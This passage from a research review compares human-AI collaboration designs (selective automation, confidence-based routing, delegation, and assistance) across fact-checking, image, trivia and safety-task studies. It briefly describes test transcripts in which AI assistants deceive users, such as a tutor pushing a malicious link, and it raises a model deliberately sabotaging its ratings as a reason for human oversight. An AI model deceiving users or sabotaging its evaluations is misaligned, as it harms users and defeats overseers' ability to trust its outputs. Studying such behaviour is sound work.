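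In the first stage, V(x) was also roughly convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a shallow bowl, so people do better on average when they see each case's own probability than when they see one average for a whole group. The best design would therefore automate the cases where the AI is confident and show people the exact probability for the rest.

### Five designs and 2,000 people

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs, in random order. The researchers had specified the number of participants and the designs beforehand in a public plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The table also shows the AI alone for comparison. Human time is averaged over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

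| Design | What people decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, with assistance on the rest | Statements from 0.33 to 0.69, with the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation, no assistance | Statements from about 0.40 to 0.67, knowing only that 57% were true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI alone | Nothing | 73.3% | 0 |
| Three-level signal | Everything, seeing one of three values (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
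| Assistance on every case | Everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People alone | Everything, knowing only that 65% were true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Selective automation did best. When people had assistance on the cases that were not automated, it was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than assistance on every case and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant. Assistance on every case was 3.5 points more accurate than people alone but 1 point less accurate than the AI alone, and it took 45 seconds of human time per statement.

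Once the system had automated the confident cases, showing people its probability on the others made no measurable difference (74.9% against 74.7%). A 0.45 or 0.6 probability that a statement is true gives people little information, and V(x) is nearly flat in that range. The three-level signal, similar to a traffic light, also worked as well as exact probabilities, so a site that has to keep people on every decision could use the simpler display.

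Which of the top two designs is better depends on how much human time is worth. For 10,000 statements, automation without assistance takes about 45 hours of human work and produces 140 more right answers than the AI alone, or about 19 minutes per extra right answer. Adding assistance takes another 11 hours and produces perhaps 20 more right answers, though that gain may be due to chance. Assistance on every case takes 124 hours and produces about 100 fewer right answers than the AI alone.

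The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed results for all five designs. The largest error was for people alone, who scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were slightly easier for people too. The researchers also trained a statistical model to combine each participant's answer with the AI's probability as accurately as possible. It reached 75.3%, so on this task a more elaborate combination could have improved very little on selective automation.

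The top two scores are partly calculated, because participants judged only the statements that a design left to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the automated part from the AI's calibrated probabilities. This is reasonable when the calibration comes from the same collection of statements, but the experiment could not show whether the automated part's actual accuracy would differ from the prediction. It also did not test distribution shift.

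### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true.

The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each source. Ideally, both weights would be about 1. People gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's probability a weight of 0.8. In an invented example, true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a probability of 0.81 (odds of about 4.3 to 1 that it is true), and a quick search turns up evidence that favours "false" by 3 to 1. The correct combination still favours "true":

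4.3 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.4 to 1

With the estimated weights, the odds reverse and the person answers "false":

4.3^0.8 ÷ 3^1.6 ≈ 0.55 to 1

Correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists, with two of the same researchers, found the reverse. The radiologists weighted their own judgement about right (0.87) but gave the AI very little weight (0.26). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but take advice. If so, a site that wants its reviewers to use an AI better would first have to find out which mistake they make.

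Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI gave a probability of 1 than on those it gave 0.5. Across all statements, though, seeing the AI's probability cut the average time only from 48 to 45 seconds, far less than the reduction among Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Seeing the probability had little effect on the quality of people's own evidence, except on statements the AI considered very likely false, where the chance that this evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

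A designer might try to offset people's overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever it is at least 75%. The researchers calculate that this could raise accuracy to 74.7% without automation. Once people learned what the inflated numbers meant, however, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than with unaltered probabilities.

### Does the kind of assistance matter?

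In this experiment, assistance was a single number. A test at Google DeepMind suggests that other kinds of help may add more on the cases a system hands over. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from the language model Gemini's answers. An AI that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, and majority votes of about five people on 80.6%.

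The system gave people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so handing them over raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had collected, without its reasoning or verdict. When people saw the AI's labels, explanations and confidence, they relied on it too much.

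A probability near 0.5 doesn't help a fact-checker decide, but a relevant quotation can settle the question even if the AI misread it. That would explain why assistance on uncertain cases helped in this test and not in the other. As the raters became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain from handing cases over may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

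Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that the approach based on V(x) does not account for evidence that the person and the AI share. Suppose both are judging whether a claim is true, and both have read the same article, which favours "true" by 3 to 1. If the person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, they will count the article twice and favour "true" by 9 to 1. If another source then favours "false" by 4 to 1, they will still answer "true", although the evidence as a whole favours "false".

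Overlap seems to have been small in the fact-checking experiment, where people could search the internet but the AI could not. The correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones. Overlap could be much larger on a task where the person and the AI read only the same short comment.

Data from another task nevertheless give a similar ranking. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. With the weaker model, the AI alone and the assisted person were about equally accurate. The model in the paper implies that a designer should withhold a weak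 AI's answers, show those of a moderately good one and let the AI answer alone once it is strong enough.

### A projection to GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, but it is now far behind. To estimate how a better model would change the results, Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with V(x) from the first stage. No participant worked with Sol, so all the figures for Sol are projections except the AI's own accuracy.

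| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Assistance on every case | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Automation, with assistance on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements for people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

On these 5,000 statements, assistance on every case is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but with Sol it is 3.4 percentage points less accurate than Sol alone. Sol is confident more often than GPT-4o, and people do worse than the AI on the cases where it is confident.

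People would still decide roughly one statement in seven under the best design, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over Sol alone. Most of the statements left to them have probabilities near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where a person is barely more accurate than Sol.

The projection assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They might trust a newer model more, which would help them in cases where it is confident. They might do worse than projected in cases where it is uncertain, because Sol has already searched the web, and a person who repeats the search may find the same inconclusive pages.

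Sol's 86.4% probably understates its accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol may also have seen the database online, which could have raised its score, but the researchers think this is unlikely to have mattered much, given its many errors. Sol also tended to give rounded probabilities, which makes it harder to choose the right cases to hand over.

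### What happens when "90%" comes to mean 60%?

The rule for automation depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the AI gives 0.90 to 1,000 statements on a new subject, but only 60% of them are true. As in the earlier example of confident errors, the system still decides these cases itself, and it makes 400 mistakes instead of the expected 100. With a corrected probability of 0.60, people would decide these statements and get about 65% right, judging from V(0.57) = 64% and V(0.65) = 67%. That would prevent only about 50 of the 300 extra mistakes. The others occur because the AI is less accurate on the new subject, which recalibration cannot fix. People who know the subject well might do much better than 65%, since V(x) describes ordinary participants checking Wikipedia claims.

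Showing the false "90%" to people instead is not clearly safer. V(0.90) does not apply, because it was measured when the AI was right on 90% of the cases it labeled "90%". Here, someone who copied the AI would be right 60% of the time. People's overconfidence in their own judgment might help, since it makes them follow their own evidence, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who saw wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases tended to accept them.

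Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that a designer can recalibrate the AI in response to slow-moving changes in the data. Recalibration requires recent cases with known answers. With 200 of them, a site could estimate what a score of 0.90 now means to within about 7 percentage points. But if the new subject appears suddenly, the system will have decided many cases before anyone has collected those answers.

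Recalibration can miss even slow change if the change affects only some cases. Suppose the new subject makes up 5% of the statements with a score of 0.90, and the system is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. The average accuracy at that score is then 88.5% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60%). After recalibration, the system will treat 0.90 as 0.885 and keep automating all of these statements, including the new ones. A rule that depends only on x must treat statements with the same x alike. To separate them, a site needs other information, such as the topic, the community or a particular word. People write down this kind of condition in conditional delegation.

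### Who should hand over the case?

In all the designs above, the system chose which cases people decided. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared this with letting people choose. The researchers asked 449 crowdworkers to sort 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible answers for each. The AI, a Google image classifier, was right on 77 of the photographs.

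| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which passed photographs to people | 87.0% |

People who could pass photographs to the AI, without first seeing its answer, did not do significantly better than people who had to answer everything, and they did worse than the AI alone. Having the AI pass photographs to people worked far better. The AI gave people every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of a person. Together they reached 87.0% accuracy, close to the 89.9% possible if each photograph always went to whichever of the two would get it right.

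Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87.0% afterwards from people's answers to all 100 photographs, so it relies on the usual assumption that a handover does not change those answers. A moderate error in that assumption would not erase the advantage, because people's overall accuracy would have to fall by 10 percentage points before the combination did no better than the AI alone.

A second experiment, with 453 people, examined why people chose badly. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to pass to the AI, a second was advised to pass it every photograph they rated below 4, and for a third the system passed those photographs automatically.

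| | Photographs passed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People did not seem reluctant to use the AI. With advice, they passed more than twice as many photographs to it, and they consistently passed on the ones they felt unsure about. Yet even the automatic rule did no better than the AI alone, because people's certainty tracked their accuracy only on easier photographs. On photographs that fewer than 70% of people identified correctly, the two were almost unrelated. The researchers call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. In a later experiment, telling people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph changed neither their accuracy nor how often they used the AI.

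These results are evidence against letting people choose case by case, but they are less informative about conditional delegation. People in these experiments had to judge their own ability on a single photograph, whereas a moderator who writes a rule judges the model's performance on a whole class of comments and can look at its predictions first. None of the comparisons in this section included rules written in advance, so it is unknown whether such rules would do better or worse than selective automation on the same cases.

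Fügener and colleagues also tested a form of distribution shift by lowering the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People alone got 48.1% right, and people who could pass photographs to the AI got 51.2%. In a simulation where the AI passed to people the photographs it was less than 50% confident about, accuracy was nine points higher than the AI's alone. This arrangement beat both the AI alone and people alone at every threshold below 95%, so the result did not depend on finding the best threshold.

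This is encouraging because the correct answers stayed the same and only the images changed, unlike in the comparison between Wikipedia and Reddit. The AI's confidence still separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones. But a blurred photograph has fewer of the details a classifier relies on, which probably lowers its confidence, while a familiar insult in an unfamiliar comment can raise it.

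### Good and bad cases that look alike

A person who knows their own abilities perfectly may still delegate badly, because they cannot tell which cases the AI handles well. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. The user sees some facts about a case and the AI sees others. If cases differ only in facts hidden from the user, the user cannot tell them apart and must delegate all of them or none.

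One of their examples of a delegate is a shopping agent that has to know the highest price worth paying for an item. The table uses the numbers from their worked example. The user knows the kind of purchase but not the state of the market, while the agent knows only the market. All 16 combinations are equally common.

| Kind of purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
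| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the difference between the chosen price and the right one. For purchase C, the user can choose 40, which has no loss. For the other three, the user's best choice is the average, 12, which has an average loss of 272.

An agent that expects to handle every purchase does best by choosing the average price in each market (14, 12, 40 and 10). This choice is exactly right in market 3 and wrong in the others. The user cannot see the market, so they have to judge the agent by its average loss on each kind of purchase. They therefore delegate purchases of kinds A, B and D and keep C.

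The designer can do better by anticipating this. If the agent will never handle C, it can ignore C's prices and choose about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0.

| | Average loss on all purchases if the agent works alone | Average loss when the user keeps C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent designed to work alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Agent designed as a delegate | 268 | 5.3 |

The second agent is worse on its own but produces a tenth of the loss when the user delegates sensibly. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. A benchmark that tests an AI by itself can therefore rank the worse delegate higher. By the same logic, a classifier for moderating comments might do better if it were tuned only on the comments that a site's rules assign to it, although none of these studies tried this.

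Finding the best delegate is hard because the designer must choose which kinds of cases the AI should serve, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. No method can solve every version of the problem efficiently unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Some versions can be solved efficiently, such as those where the user or the AI sees only a few facts that the other does not.

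A practical alternative is to release a general agent, observe what people use it for, retrain it for those uses and repeat. This process always settles on a stable set of uses, but sometimes the wrong ones. In one example, the agent ends up serving two kinds of cases when it should have served only a third kind. In simulations with more facts about each case, the process usually came close to the best result. A company that tries to maximize delegation can do far worse, because an agent that is just good enough to attract every kind of case may not be very good at any of them.

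The theory assumes that users know, for each kind of case, whether they or the AI do better on average. Fügener and colleagues' participants lacked much of that knowledge, and delegating the wrong case leads to larger losses when the agent is specialised. If a user delegated purchase C by mistake, the average loss would be 590 with the agent designed to work alone and 1,049 with the one designed as a delegate.

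## What do people add when the model is more accurate than they are?

Suppose a model judges 90 comments in 100 correctly. A moderator can improve on it only among the other ten. If the moderator would also misjudge six of those, even a perfect way of choosing between their answers adds only four right ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express this ceiling as a formula:

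best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases that people get right and the AI gets wrong

They call that share the opportunity. The risk is the share of cases that the AI gets right and people get wrong. If the moderator judges 80 comments in 100 correctly, the opportunity is 4% and the risk is 14%. Giving the moderator a random half of the 100 comments would fix two mistakes and create seven. The system becomes more accurate only if it can find the four comments without also giving the moderator many of the fourteen.

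The opportunity for people to improve on the AI can never exceed the AI's error rate, so it tends to shrink as models improve. In the fact-checking projection to GPT-5.6 Sol, people added less than half a percentage point. A capable model that rarely involves people may therefore be dividing the work sensibly. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), capable models playing a maze game involved the person mainly when the person had the shorter route, though the study had only four human players, all of them co-authors.

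### Nine kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured the most that people could add to an AI's accuracy on 1,886 items from nine sources. These included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, long stories, facts to look up, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that is well behind today's leading models. It answered every question 20 times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. On one set of factual questions it was right 98.3% of the time, so people could add at most 1.7 points, and the researchers dropped that set from the tests of routing.

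More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions, and the human answer to each was the majority answer of about three people. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so "people alone" may include people who used AI.

The researchers tried several rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the person's based on confidence. They fitted the rules on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952. The AI alone got 68.9% right, people got 49.9%, and the best rules got 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone was four questions, three of them from FACTS Search, a set of questions about facts that people can find online. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

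People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules achieved almost none of that gain because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Confidence scores were least useful on the deception transcripts, where a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence across all three sets. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it changes what the scores mean without separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet people had the most to offer on two of these sets. In one, people noticed when an assistant was coaxing a user into finding someone's email address, while the AI was better at detecting suspicious links. In another, people and the AI disagreed on 60% of the transcripts.

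### Two suggested answers, or a task in parts

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into parts, answered them, asked people to fill in the parts it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer.

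With the two suggestions, the average person's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of that gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the change was not significant. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

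The suggestions therefore helped people catch up with the AI more than they helped them correct it. But they did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, perhaps because people rarely got those right anyway.

The table counts right answers by majority vote on the 122 low-confidence test questions.

| Questions | Number | People alone | People with two suggestions | Task in parts | AI alone |
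|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (online facts) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting the task helped when people could look up the facts one at a time. For example, the question of who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born can be split into two searches. Splitting also helped with long stories, but people contributed almost nothing there because the AI was confident about 99.5% of the parts and answered those itself.

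The method did badly on science questions that involve several constraints at once, and it failed on every deception transcript. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The method's AI split the task into ten questions about gardening matters such as weeds and ground cover, so nobody considered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Getting none of 17 yes-or-no questions right is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the combined answers did not address the question.

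These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Xu and colleagues collected data from 420 people without assistance, 46 with suggestions and 59 with split tasks, but do not report assigning them to these groups at random. The gains on individual question sets are also measured on as few as two questions.

### A follow-up on safety tasks

Some of the same researchers then looked for tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks such as spotting unsafe plans, deception and factual errors. The table compares people with versions of Anthropic's Sonnet in this study and with GPT-5-mini in the earlier one. The last two figures for Xu and colleagues are calculated from the others.

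| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right, AI wrong (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| AI right, people wrong (risk) | About 28% | 15.5% |
| Perfect routing | About 78% | 78.0% |

In the second study, the hybrid answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, even though the risk was only slightly larger than the opportunity, which should have made routing easier. This average overstates how well routing performed, because the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

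Assistance also made people less accurate on items Sonnet got wrong, where they had the opportunity to correct it. Their accuracy on these items was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. This happened even though the study showed people up to three candidate answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage them from simply following its top answer. On items Sonnet got right, people were 7.3 points more accurate with help. Overall accuracy hardly differed (61.7% with help and 62.5% without), which hid the drop on items Sonnet got wrong.

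The groups took part in separate studies, and Shi and colleagues' records do not show that participants were randomly assigned, so differences between the participants could explain part of the drop. It is still a serious warning because it is large and because there was a similar drop with split tasks, from 36.2% to 21.8%, measured against Google's Gemini.

### Why fact-checking went better

In the fact-checking test at Google DeepMind by Jain and colleagues, routing by confidence did produce complementarity, because people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about. Those sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain was:

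0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points

In Xu and colleagues' study, people were less accurate than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident, with 43 right answers to the AI's 46. A system gains nothing on average by handing a group of questions like this to people unless it can also predict which ones they will get right.

The fact-checking task also suited people better. They could search for evidence about one sentence, whereas many of Xu and colleagues' questions needed expert knowledge or long calculations. Results on FACTS Search, the question set most like fact-checking, support this explanation. Routing improved accuracy there by 1.7 points, about as much as in the DeepMind study, although that is only three more correct answers on 180 questions.

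The studies also differed in the form of assistance. Xu and colleagues showed participants proposed answers. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, each with a separate group of raters, and the best kind showed only search results and quotations. When the AI's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

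Adding search results and quotations to routing raised overall accuracy by another two points, but practice may explain part of that gain because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the evidence no longer helped, and practised raters working without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

A site can therefore test whether routing is worthwhile before building it. It needs a few hundred cases where the AI is unsure and the correct answer is reliably known, to check whether its own reviewers are more accurate than the AI on them.

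### Trusting an AI before and after seeing its answer

Results from a quiz tournament are more encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete over 24 games with 16 AI agents as possible teammates. The game separated two decisions that most studies combine. In one phase, which tested delegation, teams chose whether to let an AI answer on its own or to mute it, without knowing what its answer would be. In the other, which tested assistance, teams wrote down their own answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs, and then settled on a final answer, a choice Gor and colleagues call adoption.

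The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had never muted their AIs, according to an estimate of what the muted AIs would have done. The teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time and usually acted too late, after it had already lost them points. Recent accuracy influenced their choice most, and a team that relies on it has to see several mistakes before it reacts.

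The 1,440 adoption decisions went better:

| Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The team's own first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Any of the three answers right | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were half a point more accurate than perfect routing among the three original answers. This is possible because perfect routing is a ceiling only for systems that choose between existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can also exchange information and reach an answer that neither side proposed. Players sometimes did this, but the difference may be partly due to the different methods used to mark the players' answers and the AIs'.

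The players had several advantages over the participants in the other studies. They knew the subject, discussed each question and committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. They could also compare two AIs, and agreement between the AIs was the most common reason they gave for changing an answer. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

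The results may not carry over to ordinary work. The question writers exploited weaknesses of both AI and people so that each could help the other, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine teams are too few to show how much teams differ. Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary the help players received, so the study cannot show which of the players' advantages mattered most.

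### Reasons other than accuracy

Jain and colleagues argue that people should remain involved even if AI becomes more accurate overall. One of their reasons is that human values change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. They consider people by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences.

The experiments above provide little evidence about this argument because they required questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues chose tasks with verifiable answers, and Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. A dispute about whether a forum should allow harsh political satire has no verifiable answer, so a low score for people on these tests does not show that an AI should settle it.

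But people are right by definition only about their own preferences. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the task was to say which of two replies the person in a conversation had preferred, so other people had to guess, just as the AI did. A moderator judging what a community finds offensive is in a similar position.

People can also express their values without deciding every case. In an online discussion of the DeepMind paper, Sophie Bridgers, writing for Jain and colleagues, describes an AI that drafts principles from what people have told it. People then criticise the draft, and their objections can reveal values the AI missed or exceptions they forgot to mention. Bridgers maintains that people must make the final judgement on whether the principles are acceptable. Her argument strongly supports human control of a moderation policy, but gives much less support to having a person approve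 every comment.

Jain and colleagues also mention legal requirements for human oversight in the EU's AI Act, the loss of jobs, and the danger that people gradually lose influence over society. They warn that if AI alone keeps outperforming teams, there will be "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". That conclusion is too strong if people have a right to decide certain questions themselves or to hold somebody responsible for the answer, since those reasons do not depend on who is more accurate. However, replacing the AI's verdicts with people's on every sentence in the DeepMind test would have caused about 71 more mistakes per 1,000 sentences.

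People are also worth keeping because an AI may be untrustworthy in ways that other AIs fail to notice. Jain and colleagues suggest that a capable model could deliberately sabotage its ratings. Shi and colleagues did not test sabotage, but they found that mistakes overlapped less between people and a model than between two models. Perfect routing between a person and either Sonnet or Gemini would have reached 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% between Sonnet and Gemini.

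This benefit depends on people judging independently. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers from the AI, and 84.9% with split tasks, although the unassisted group had only 11 people. If a human check is meant to catch what the AI misses, reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

When a person's independent judgment differs from the AI's, the case is worth a closer look, but the person need not automatically overrule the AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two was right on 28.2% of items, and the person was right in 45% of those cases. Finding all such disagreements would require a person to judge every item. A site with too many cases for that could compare independent judgments on a sample.
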